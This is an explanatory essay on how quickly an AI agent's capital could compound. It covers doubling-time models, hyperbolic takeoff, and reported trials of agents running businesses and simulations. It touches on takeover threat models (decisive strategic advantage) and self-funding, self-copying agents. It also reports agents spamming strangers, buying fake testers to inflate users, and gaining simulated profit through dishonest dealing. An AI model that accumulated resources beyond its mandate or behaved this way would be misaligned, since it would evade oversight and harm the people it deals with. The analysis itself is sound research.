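# How fast an AI's resources could grow once it controls capital

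## What a doubling time is and how compounding works

An AI system's resource growth is the increase over time in what it can spend, run and build, and in how much it can influence people's decisions. An *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a bank account, can use money to get more money. It can buy shares, advertise a product, rent computers to run more copies of itself, or order machines for a factory. The speed of this growth matters for *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Banks, courts and governments would have plenty of time to respond to an AI whose resources double every ten years, but very little if they double every month.

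Growth is usually measured by *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. The quantity is often *capital*, which means money and productive assets, including computers, factories and shares in companies. *Strategic resources* are those that give power over outcomes beyond money: computing power, technology, information, allies, and political or military influence. Computers belong in both groups because they earn money and also run the AI. Money buys some strategic resources at a nearly fixed rate, so twice the money rents about twice as many computers if the price holds. It can hardly buy others, such as an ally's loyalty.

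### Abilities, resources and the world economy

People arguing about takeoff often mix up growth in an AI's abilities, one AI's resources, and the world economy. All three can grow at once, at very different speeds.

An AI's abilities come from better algorithms, more computation and more data. If AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, progress may accelerate in a feedback loop called an *intelligence explosion*. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at a year or less, and that of computation per dollar at about two years. But these are measures of efficiency, and ability itself has no agreed unit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players, have risen in a roughly straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of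 a more basic measure, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. So whether chess ability "doubles" at all depends on the scale. Dollars and chips do have agreed units, which is a good reason to treat the growth of resources as a separate question.

For the resources of a single actor, the nearest thing to a measured series comes from the AI companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The spending grows about fourfold a year, which is a doubling every six months. OpenAI's grows threefold, a doubling every seven and a half months or so. People run these companies and outside investors supply part of the money, so the series does not measure what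 an AI could do by reinvesting its own profits. It does establish that an organisation can double its purchases of computing power about twice a year and keep going for six doublings. (Epoch AI's annual figure for Anthropic, close to $40 billion, is one quarter's spending times four. The same scaling applied to revenue gives a *run rate*: current revenue scaled up to a full year, which is not revenue already earned over a year.)

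The world economy doubles far more slowly. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought about the economics of advanced AI for about twenty years, puts its doubling time at a couple of decades in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Paul Christiano also defines a slow takeoff in terms of doublings of world output. An *industrial explosion*, a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, is one way world output could start doubling faster.

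An AI's capital can double every year for a long time without noticeably changing world economic figures, because it starts so small. A million dollars is about a hundred-millionth of the world's annual output. The AI's capital cannot grow faster than the world economy forever, because it must eventually slow down or make up most of that economy. How far ahead a leader gets before then depends partly on *technological diffusion*, the spread of its techniques to others through trade, copying, hiring or leaks. If little spreads, the lead compounds and could become a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to.

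### Owning capital and directing it

*Control of capital* is the practical power to decide how to use assets, with or without legal ownership. The resources an AI controls can therefore grow even if it legally owns nothing. A fund manager has this control over clients' money, and an agent with the password to a company's trading account has it over the money in that account. In a looser sense, an AI also has it when a board follows its advice without checking.

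The legal position still affects the growth rate. An owner can withdraw the profits, which leaves less to reinvest, or close the account, in which case the AI loses all the capital it controlled. But an AI that only directs capital may start with much more of it. A company might put an agent in charge of a $100 million purchasing budget on its first day, and growing a small stake to that size would take many doublings.

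### The basic model

Write K for capital and r for the return it earns per unit of time. Let s be the *reinvestment share*, the fraction of earnings put back into growth rather than spent or paid out, and let d be the fraction of capital lost per unit of time to wear, theft, fines and failed ventures. Over a short interval dt the capital earns r·K·dt. Of that, s·r·K·dt goes back in, while d·K·dt disappears. Hence

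dK/dt = (s·r − d)·K

The bracket is the growth rate, g = s·r − d. Starting from K0, the solution is K(t) = K0·exp(g·t), and it reaches 2·K0 when exp(g·t) = 2, so

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

A high return is poor evidence of fast growth unless one also knows the share of earnings reinvested, s, and the rate at which capital is lost, d. Suppose an AI earns 10% a month on its capital, reinvests 80% of the earnings and loses 2% of the capital a month. Then g is 6% a month and the doubling time is 11.6 months (11.9 if the earnings arrive once a month rather than continuously). If losses rise to 5% a month, the growth rate halves to 3% and the doubling time rises to 23 months, even though the AI still earns 10%. If losses stay at 2% but the owner takes out four fifths of the earnings, the capital stops growing.

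The equation leaves out borrowing and new investment, which add a further term. This outside money can make a company grow much faster than its profits alone would allow, as it does for the AI companies.

The pure exponential model also leaves out costs that do not shrink with the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) includes such a cost in its equation for capital, K: dK/dt = r·K^ζ − δ·K − χ. δ is the rate of depreciation, and χ is the cost of deploying the AI, which depends on how capable the system is and not on how much capital it has. If ζ = 1, the net return (r − δ) is 6% a month and deployment costs $3,000 a month, the AI needs more than $50,000 before its capital grows. Below that, the deployment cost exceeds the return and the capital shrinks. The pure exponential model is therefore wrong for very small sums, because it assumes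 they grow at the same rate as large ones.

### Copies that pay for more copies

An AI can put its earnings into more of itself. Suppose each running copy nets e dollars a year after its running costs, adding a copy costs c dollars (mostly for the chips), and all earnings go into new copies. With N copies the fleet earns e·N a year, which buys (e/c)·N new copies, so dN/dt = (e/c)·N. The growth rate is e/c and

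doubling time = ln 2 · c/e ≈ 0.69·c/e

The *payback time*, the time a copy takes to earn back its own cost, is c/e, so the fleet doubles in about 70% of the payback time. If the payback time is a year, the fleet doubles in just over eight months, because new copies start earning before the old ones have earned back their cost. Suppose a fleet has 1,200 copies and a payback time of twelve months. In the first month, the copies earn enough to buy 100 more. In the second month, 1,300 copies buy 108, and in the third, 1,408 copies buy 117. Doubling would take the full payback time only if the fleet saved its earnings for the whole year and then spent them all at once.

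The 0.69 factor applies to large fleets, or to an AI that can rent computers by the hour. A single copy cannot buy a twelfth of a copy each month, so it takes 12 months to buy a second. The two copies then need six months to buy a third, and the three need four months to buy a fourth. The first doubling therefore takes 12 months, the second 10, and the third about 9.1, and later doublings approach 8.3 months.

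Waiting for delivery slows growth more. If a copy starts to earn only after a lag L, the growth rate must satisfy g = (e/c)·exp(−g·L), because the copies that fund today's purchases were ordered at least L ago. With a payback time c/e of twelve months, a six-month lag raises the doubling time from 8.3 months to 11.8.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman does this sum for an AI running on an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. The chip cost about $30,000, and he reckons that its raw computation is close to that of a human brain. If the AI did work worth $100 an hour, as skilled workers do, it would earn the price of another chip in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of unbroken work. The formula then gives a doubling time of under nine days.

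Each number in the calculation could change. The $100 is what skilled work earns while skilled workers are scarce, and a large fleet of AIs would drive it down. The chip price is the price at today's pace of production. Shulman himself points out that expanding production very fast would cost more, because chip factories are meant to pay for themselves over many years. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover the whole value of the plant within a year, it would have to raise its prices to about two and a half times their level. He replies that the gap between wages and chip prices is wide enough to absorb a large increase. He is right about the arithmetic, since even at ten times the price per chip, the formula gives a doubling time of under three months. The weaker assumption is that the software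 on a single chip can do a skilled professional's job without help, so the calculation is best read as showing what would follow if it could.

### From a million to a trillion

Growth from $1 million to $1 trillion is growth by a factor of a million, and twenty doublings multiply a sum by 1,048,576. At a steady doubling time D, the time needed to get from K0 to some target is

time = D · log2(target / K0)

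| Starting sum | Doublings to $1 trillion | D = 1 month | D = 3 months | D = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 10 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| $1 million | 20 | 20 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| $1,000 | 30 | 30 months | 7.5 years | 30 years |

The time an AI needs to reach a given amount of capital is proportional to its doubling time, but falls only logarithmically as its starting sum rises. An AI that starts with $1 million and doubles its capital every year would reach $1 trillion in about twenty years. Halving the doubling time would cut that to about ten years. To get there as quickly while still doubling once a year, the AI would have to start with $1 billion, because a thousandfold change in the starting sum changes the number of doublings by only about ten.

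Exponential growth also produces nearly all of its absolute gain in the last few doublings. Halfway through, after ten doublings, the AI has about $1 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the target. One doubling before the end, it has half. Anyone who tracks the AI's total capital but not its growth rate will see little to worry about for most of the period.

The table's assumption of a steady doubling time is doubtful. Hardly any method of making money that turns $1 million into $2 million will also turn $500 billion into $1 trillion in the same time.

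### When the return changes with size

A small change to the model lets the return depend on the amount of capital:

dK/dt = a·K^p

The growth rate is now a·K^(p−1). If p equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the rate falls as capital grows, as it would for an investor who takes the best opportunities first. If p is above 1, the rate rises as capital grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is called *superexponential growth*. In each case, a doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

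We can see how much p matters by assuming the first doubling takes twelve months and again counting the time from $1 million to $1 trillion.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | $1 million to $1 trillion | Time to infinity on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | about 2,470 years | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | 42 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 20 years | never |
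| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 11 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 would look almost the same during the first few doublings, but they end up thirty years apart.

The last column comes from rearranging the equation to K^(−p)·dK = a·dt and adding up the time needed for every increase from K0 to infinity. For p above 1 the total is finite:

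time to infinity = K0^(1−p) / ((p − 1)·a)

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Growth with p above 1 is also called hyperbolic growth, because the simplest such curve is a hyperbola. The rule about starting sums changes too. At p = 1.5, starting with a thousandth as much makes the wait for the singularity about 32 times longer, rather than adding a fixed number of doublings at a constant pace.

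When the growth rate is rising, a quantity doubles sooner than its current growth rate implies. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 1.39 in which the initial growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the quantity doubles in 3.94 months because the rate rises in the meantime.

The best argument that p could be above 1 for an AI that controls capital comes from Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Extra chips can therefore run more copies and also train a better model, so that each copy gets more done with the same computation. Suppose output is proportional to I·T^c, where I is the computation spent on running the model and T is the computation spent on training it. The exponent c is around 1, though this is quite uncertain. At c = 1, doubling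 both I and T quadruples the output. Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AIs make only chips. If K is the stock of chips and q is the fraction used for training, dK/dt is proportional to (1 − q)·K·T^c, and dT/dt = q·K. In the informal explanation that accompanies the equations, each doubling of K also doubles T and so raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^c, which would make p = 2 at c = 1. The exact solution grows more slowly, because T is a running total that lags behind K. At c = 1, p approaches 1.5, so growth is still hyperbolic.

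The calculation generously assumes that chips never wear out, all output is reinvested in chips, and prices stay the same however much the AIs produce. Epoch AI also expects that, after some number of doublings, more training will stop reducing the computation needed to run the AIs, because any piece of work requires some minimum amount. For example, no amount of training will let a model produce a new word fragment with less than about one arithmetic operation.

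The computer industry's history, by contrast, suggests a low value of p. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each doubling of the world's computing power has historically raised the industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. If the industry had spent all its revenue on more computers at a constant price, p would have been about 0.2. He attributes this to computers being able to do only a small part of the economy's tasks, so that extra computation ran into diminishing returns while everything else stayed the same. He expects that AI able to replace people in all kinds of work would raise the fifth to one or more. The two sources are compatible because they describe different machines, and p depends on how close an AI is to being able to do every job that its own growth requires.

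Ege Erdil's essay *Hyperbolic takeoff*, published on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses a rising-returns equation to estimate how fast a takeoff might be. The equation is dx/dt = r·x^(1+B), where x is the output of AI systems as a fraction of gross world product and 1 + B is the exponent called p above. The constant r sets the time scale but not the shape of the curve. B sets how strongly growth accelerates, and if B is above zero, x reaches infinity in finite time. Before AI can substitute for human effort, progress depends on f, what people spend on AI, and dx/dt = r·f^(1+B). Afterwards, AI output adds to that effort, and dx/dt = r·(x + f)^(1+B).

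Erdil set B to 0.5, based on David Roodman's fit of a similar model to the history of world output. He estimated r at about 3, some sixty times the figure for human civilisation, using AI revenue of about $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment of around $100 billion. If the entire world product went into improving AI from the day it could replace human effort, the model would reach infinity in eight months, and world output would double for the first time in about 70 days. Erdil thought this was too fast, because spending the whole world product on AI would drive up the price of everything AI needs. He considered 10% to 20% a more realistic limit. Starting from 10%, the model would reach infinity in a little over two years.

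The estimate of r depends on the difference between two rough revenue figures a year apart, so the eight-month figure deserves little weight. It also describes the whole world's AI effort, not the growth of one system. But the essay usefully shows that even in a model built to produce explosive growth, an abrupt arrival of human-level AI is followed by months in which output is finite and measurable.

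### Full markets, ceilings and slow loops

An AI that sells something will run out of customers. The standard model for this is the logistic curve:

dK/dt = g·K·(1 − K/M)

Here M is the largest size the market can support. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) credits the curve to the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst, who added a limit, the environment's carrying capacity, to Thomas Malthus's exponential model of population. While K is a small part of M, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential, so the early part of the curve doesn't show that growth will slow. At half of M the growth rate has fallen by half, and at nine tenths it is a tenth of what it was. Going from 1% of the market to 50% takes 6.6 of the original doubling times, against 5.6 for a pure exponential. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 6.6, even though K less than doubles.

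When a market is full, an AI with capital can keep growing by investing its profits elsewhere. Twenty doublings would probably consist of a series of growth curves, each flattening as the next began, and the average pace would depend on how quickly the AI found new and larger markets.

No real process follows the hyperbolic case to its end either, and Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models believes otherwise. One reason is that resources such as energy are limited. By the figures Shulman gave 80,000 Hours, humanity uses about 10^13 watts, and about 2×10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. An industry that captured 5% to 10% of that sunlight could double today's energy use ten or eleven times. To keep growing after that, it would have to expand beyond Earth or get more out of each watt.

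Another reason is that reinvesting money takes time. After earning a dollar, an AI must order a chip, wait for it, install it and put it to work before that dollar earns anything. Ord calls the length of one such loop the generation time. The doubling time is different because it also depends on how much each loop gains. For example, a loop that doubles its input in one month and a loop that quadruples it in two have the same doubling time but different generation times. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules this out, no matter how much each loop gains. Li and colleagues reach the same result for their own delayed-feedback models, where any fixed delay prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

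In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord retells, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Real computers could not keep to this schedule, because chip factories need time to produce each new generation.

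This argument doesn't rule out very fast growth. Ord guesses that growth in AI research would speed up for as long as the loop is getting shorter, then settle into a steady exponential at the fastest pace the loop allows, and flatten only as it nears some ceiling. Capital could follow the same course. Growth can also be superexponential without ever reaching infinity, as with a sum that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on.

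The best-known extrapolation of hyperbolic growth dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to one to two thousand years of world population data. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It fitted the data well because each doubling of the population during the second millennium had taken about half as long as the one before. But the population now grows by about 1% a year, which is a doubling time of about seventy years.

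## What AI agents earn today when given money

Capital compounds only if it earns a positive return. To test whether AI agents can earn one, several companies since 2025 have given them real or simulated money and told them to make more. Most of the agents given real money lost some of it. The best result came from vending machines in an AI company's offices, where people stocked the shelves and the customers already worked in the building.

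### Two runs by Bottleneck Labs

Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, published two such trials in 2026. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had its own computer, an email address, unlimited use of the model and $350. It also had a working business, an iPhone app called GutCheck with 61 users. People had set up the accounts and told the agent to grow the business as much as possible. A day later, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and $250.50 of the $350 remained.

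The agent made some sound changes to the app's code and then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, and login errors kept it from buying adverts through Apple and Meta. It paid $99.50 for fifty testers to push up the number of users. In the last twelve hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The set-up caused part of the failure. The bank's card-issuing service, which Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested properly, was broken, and a web browser used up the computer's memory and froze the run for three hours.

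The headline loss was $447, but the balances fell by only $99.50, which paid for the testers. The other $347.50 was most likely the cost of running the model. Bottleneck Labs included that cost in its next trial, where the reported loss of "nearly $3,200" combines about $2,800 for running the models with about $360 spent from the accounts.

In the trial that Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reported on 5 September, seven models were each given $300 and told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Each had a computer, a bank account and a way to take payments. Their combined $2,100 fell to $1,740.20. No outsider paid them anything; the only income was $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted eleven genuine visitors. Bottleneck Labs cut two runs short because the agents were pestering strangers. Almost every agent chose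 to sleep for most of its time, in one case for more than 40 hours on end, so 72 hours overstates how long they worked.

The agents finished with 83% of their cash unspent, so a lack of capital did not hold them back. Giving them $3,000 each would probably have earned them nothing either. If the agents had paid for their own computation, the average one would have run out of money after two days and lost about $450 over three.

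These trials were short and small, and Bottleneck Labs published them itself. Each model had one attempt. No person tried the same task with the same money, and many human founders would also sell nothing in three days.

A longer attempt had just begun at the end of September 2026. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent with $100 and 60 days to bring in $10,000. A person set up its accounts, since an AI cannot legally do so, and the agent then chose to sell a $39 guide to running agents like itself. By the end of day two, it had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also found another AI selling similar kits whose site still showed no revenue after about 200 days. All of these figures are self-reported, but they make it harder to attribute agents' lack of revenue to short trials.

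### Vending machines and shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, had a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff talked Claudius into selling at a loss, and it missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only noted the request. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

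The second phase went better. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and it got software for tracking customers, a record of what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. By December 2025 it had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it rarely had a losing week. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. This made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

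This is the closest any of the real-money trials came to a profitable business, but people delivered the goods, stocked the machines and stepped in when the agents had trouble with customers. Claudius didn't need to advertise because its customers were colleagues who could message it at work. Anthropic does not say whether the profits account for the cost of running the models. Wall Street Journal reporters took over another machine and set about exploiting its agent, which started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism describes the outcome as financial ruin.

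Andon Labs then gave agents whole shops to run. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna chooses the stock, deals with suppliers and manages the human staff, who do the physical work. In the first two weeks, Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders thought this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and the shop did not make a profit in that time.

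bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report that cites Bloomberg, put the early loss at about $13,000. It also gave Luna's own estimate that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, half of which would go on rent. Later figures conflict. After four months Luna was $62,000 down, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. A month later, in September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted the news site SFGate as saying that $60,000 was left, which would make the loss $40,000. Perhaps the earlier figure was really the balance, since $62,000 in August and $60,000 in September would fit together. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the smaller loss. But rent is not the whole problem, because SFGate found that the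 shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

Andon's café in Stockholm opened the same month under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that by 12 May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon hoped that much of this was a one-off setup cost. Six months later the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's *tokens*, the word fragments AI companies charge for, cost at least as much as the café took in. The café had taken roughly $200 a day in its first four weeks, which ten purchases would match only at $20 each, so sales have probably fallen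 since the opening.

Andon opened these businesses to learn where agents fail, and a company seeking a profit would be unlikely to start with a gift shop in an expensive neighbourhood. The losses are therefore better evidence of what an agent does when nobody has chosen an easy business for it than of the best an agent could do with $100,000, for which they are weak evidence.

### Simulated businesses and paid tasks

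Agents do much better in Vending-Bench 2, Andon's simulation of a vending-machine business. A model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year without human help. According to Epoch AI, it must handle stock, prices, dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refunds, and its score is the average final balance over five runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is 22 times the starting balance, equivalent to doubling about every 2.7 months. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, equivalent to doubling about every 1.7 months.

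The simulated business earns much more than the AI costs to run. TechFeed reports that one run uses 60 to 100 million tokens. At about $10 per million tokens, the average in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial, a run would cost $600 to $1,000, compared with a gain of nearly $10,700. If a copy could set up a business like this for $500 and earn the same profit evenly over the year, it would earn back the $500 in 19 days, and a fleet of such copies would double in about two weeks.

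That is unrealistic because every new copy would need a good site with customers who were not already buying from another machine, and the simulation provides the site for free. The 2.7-month figure also doesn't describe steady compounding, since putting another $11,000 into the same machine would not sell many more drinks. Some of the simulated profit came from dishonest dealing. Theft or fraud could also bring a real agent money for a time, but the agent would risk losing everything when someone noticed.

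The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients have paid for, in fields such as product design, architecture and video. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Manus, the best agent at the time of release, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That score is more than a year old and a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Even a high score would not show that an agent could win contracts, because the index provides the client, the brief and the files.

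### When a copy costs more than it earns

A few projects require agents to cover their own costs. Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026, starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, which it uses to pay for its servers and computation. It can build products, launch websites and sell services. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the experiment ends if the wallet reaches zero, and an agent that makes a profit can start a copy of itself with its own wallet. This design would let a fleet of agents fund its own growth. Pplware reports no earnings, so Automaton is evidence that someone can build such a system, but not yet that the system can make a profit.

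The formula for copies that pay for more copies shows when such a fleet would grow. Split each copy's net earnings into ρ, its revenue per day, and m, the daily cost of keeping it in business, including tokens, rent, wages and stock. With c again the cost of adding a copy,

doubling time = ln 2 · c / (ρ − m)

The fleet breaks even when ρ = m. If ρ is below m, the fleet shrinks and has no doubling time, and a copy with savings of K0 lasts K0 / (m − ρ) days. Running twice as many copies doubles the rate of loss. Extra capital only keeps an agent running longer in this case, though it would let the agent grow if fixed costs were its only problem.

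*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes a simulation in which each world has six agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, that start with 38 units of energy. An agent loses 3 units a day and another 0.08 for every call to its model, and it stops permanently when it runs out. It can earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, and three puzzles appear each day.

In the twelve worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They made 18,349 calls and were active for a total of 791 agent-days, which cost about 3,840 units. The average agent thus earned 1.2 units a day, spent 4.9 and lasted 11 of the 25 days. The three daily puzzles were worth 70 units together, and keeping all six agents going cost about 29, but the agents solved too few puzzles to cover that. Zhang and Shang built the worlds to study how agents trade and vote, and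 they set the prices themselves, so the ratio of income to cost does not carry over to real money. The agents' failure also differs in kind from those of the real businesses, because they did not have to find customers and any correct answer earned its reward automatically.

### Why skill at tasks is not enough

The agents in the real businesses did many individual tasks well, although this does not guarantee that a business will have customers. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. To hire a barista, the AI advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026).

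Finding customers was the main obstacle for Bottleneck Labs' agents. One of them, based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, built a service that checks publicly available code for problems. A developer who received a free check said publicly that it was useful, but nobody paid for one. A person starting a business can ask friends, post in a forum or visit a shop, but an agent with a new email address looks like a spammer, and many of these agents soon behaved like spammers. AI companies do earn billions of dollars from what their models produce, but people run those companies and find the buyers. Trading in financial markets avoids this obstacle because a trader doesn't need to win customers.

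An agent can sometimes reach people through someone they already trust. Bottleneck Labs reports that while running GutCheck, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent asked the founder of a patient support group for permission to mention the app on the group's forum. He said yes, and agreed to post the message himself when the site's security check blocked the agent. That depended on one person's kindness and would be hard to repeat for thousands of copies of the agent.

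Owners also have to trust an agent with their money, and so far they have good reason not to. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to payment systems so that it would always check with a person before buying. This prevents expensive mistakes, but the business can buy things only as fast as someone can approve them. The check was needed because Claudius could be misled. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for Claudius's new AI manager. Claudius then confused choosing the name with choosing the manager and announced that a human employee had won the job.

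Some failures appear only over weeks. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When earlier orders drop out of the window, Mona can no longer take them into account. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and the problem became clear only when the shop had to close.

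Adding more copies of a model does not necessarily correct such errors. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, an AI manager called Seymour Cash to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Identical agents may all make the same mistake, so they may lack the check that a human firm can get by hiring a sceptic to oversee a lenient salesman.

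### Whether break-even could come suddenly

These results all describe models from 2025 and 2026, and models improve quickly. An agent that loses money this year could make money next year, and the change could look abrupt. The formula partly supports this. Suppose a copy costs $100 a day to keep in business and $10,000 to add.

| Revenue per copy per day | Profit per day | Doubling time of the fleet |
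|---|---|---|
| $90 | −$10 | none, the fleet shrinks |
| $101 | $1 | 19 years |
| $110 | $10 | 23 months |
| $150 | $50 | 4.6 months |
| $200 | $100 | 10 weeks |

Growth is slow just above break-even and speeds up quickly after that. If revenue per copy rose by 10% a month, the fleet would be doubling every ten weeks a little over seven months after breaking even. Someone who had seen only losses up to break-even would have little warning. Copying could make the change more sudden, because once one agent found a profitable method, every other copy could use it the same day.

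Project Vend is the best real example of rapid improvement. Anthropic reported a failing shop in June 2025 and a mostly profitable one in December. But the model, tools, instructions and procedures all changed in between, and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from a more capable model. Newer models also don't always do better. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Opus 4.8 a step back in performance, although it behaved more honestly than earlier versions, and two months later Opus 5 set the benchmark's record.

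The argument also holds only if revenue is already close to cost. Bottleneck Labs' agents earned nothing, so growth of 10% a month would leave their revenue at zero. The accounts of a business with no sales don't show how close it is to getting its first customer. Mona's café has customers, but on a day when Mona's tokens cost as much as the café takes in, making the tokens free would leave only that day's takings to pay for the coffee, the barista and the rent. Cheaper AI would help most in online services, where running the model is the largest cost, so that is probably where revenue is most likely to overtake cost suddenly.

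Competition would reduce the gain. Andon also runs a version of its simulation in which several models sell at the same location. TechFeed reports that in a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, more than a third less than Opus 5 averages alone. This is weak evidence, because it is only one round and the two versions have different rules. But if a better model lets one agent break even, it will probably do the same for that agent's competitors, which will be selling to the same customers.

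Skyfall AI, a start-up, said in July 2026 that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and give its AI control of prices, marketing, customer support and finance. People would handle only legal and regulatory duties, such as filing taxes. The AI would inherit paying customers and whatever trust the previous owners had earned, which would remove the obstacle that stopped so many earlier agents. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the company aims to double the business's revenue within six months. Even if it succeeded, profit would matter more than revenue, because a company can double its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in.

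## Trading and investing, and why returns fall as the sum grows

An AI that trades in financial markets needs someone to take the other side of each trade, but it doesn't need customers. If its forecasts are better than those behind current prices, it can buy what is underpriced, sell what is overpriced and reinvest the profit immediately. This could multiply a small sum very quickly, but large sums grow more slowly because large orders move prices against the trader.

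### How fast prediction alone could multiply money

Suppose an AI can bet at even odds on a series of coin tosses and knows that each coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If it stakes everything every time, the first tail ruins it. If it stakes almost nothing, it hardly grows. The *Kelly rule* gives the best stake for long-run growth. As Thorp (1997), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, describes it, the bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For this coin the best stake is 20% of the AI's money, and the growth rate per toss is

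0.6·ln(1.2) + 0.4·ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

The money then doubles about every 34 tosses. If the AI staked 40% each time, it would slowly lose money even though every bet was in its favour.

The same reasoning works for investments. Let μ be an investment's expected annual return above the risk-free rate r, and let σ be its *volatility*, the standard deviation of its annual return. An investor who holds f dollars of it for every dollar of capital grows, if returns follow a normal distribution, at the rate

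g = r + f·μ − f²·σ²/2

The last term reflects the damage that swings do to compounding, since a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to repair. Growth is fastest at f = μ/σ², where

g = r + S²/2

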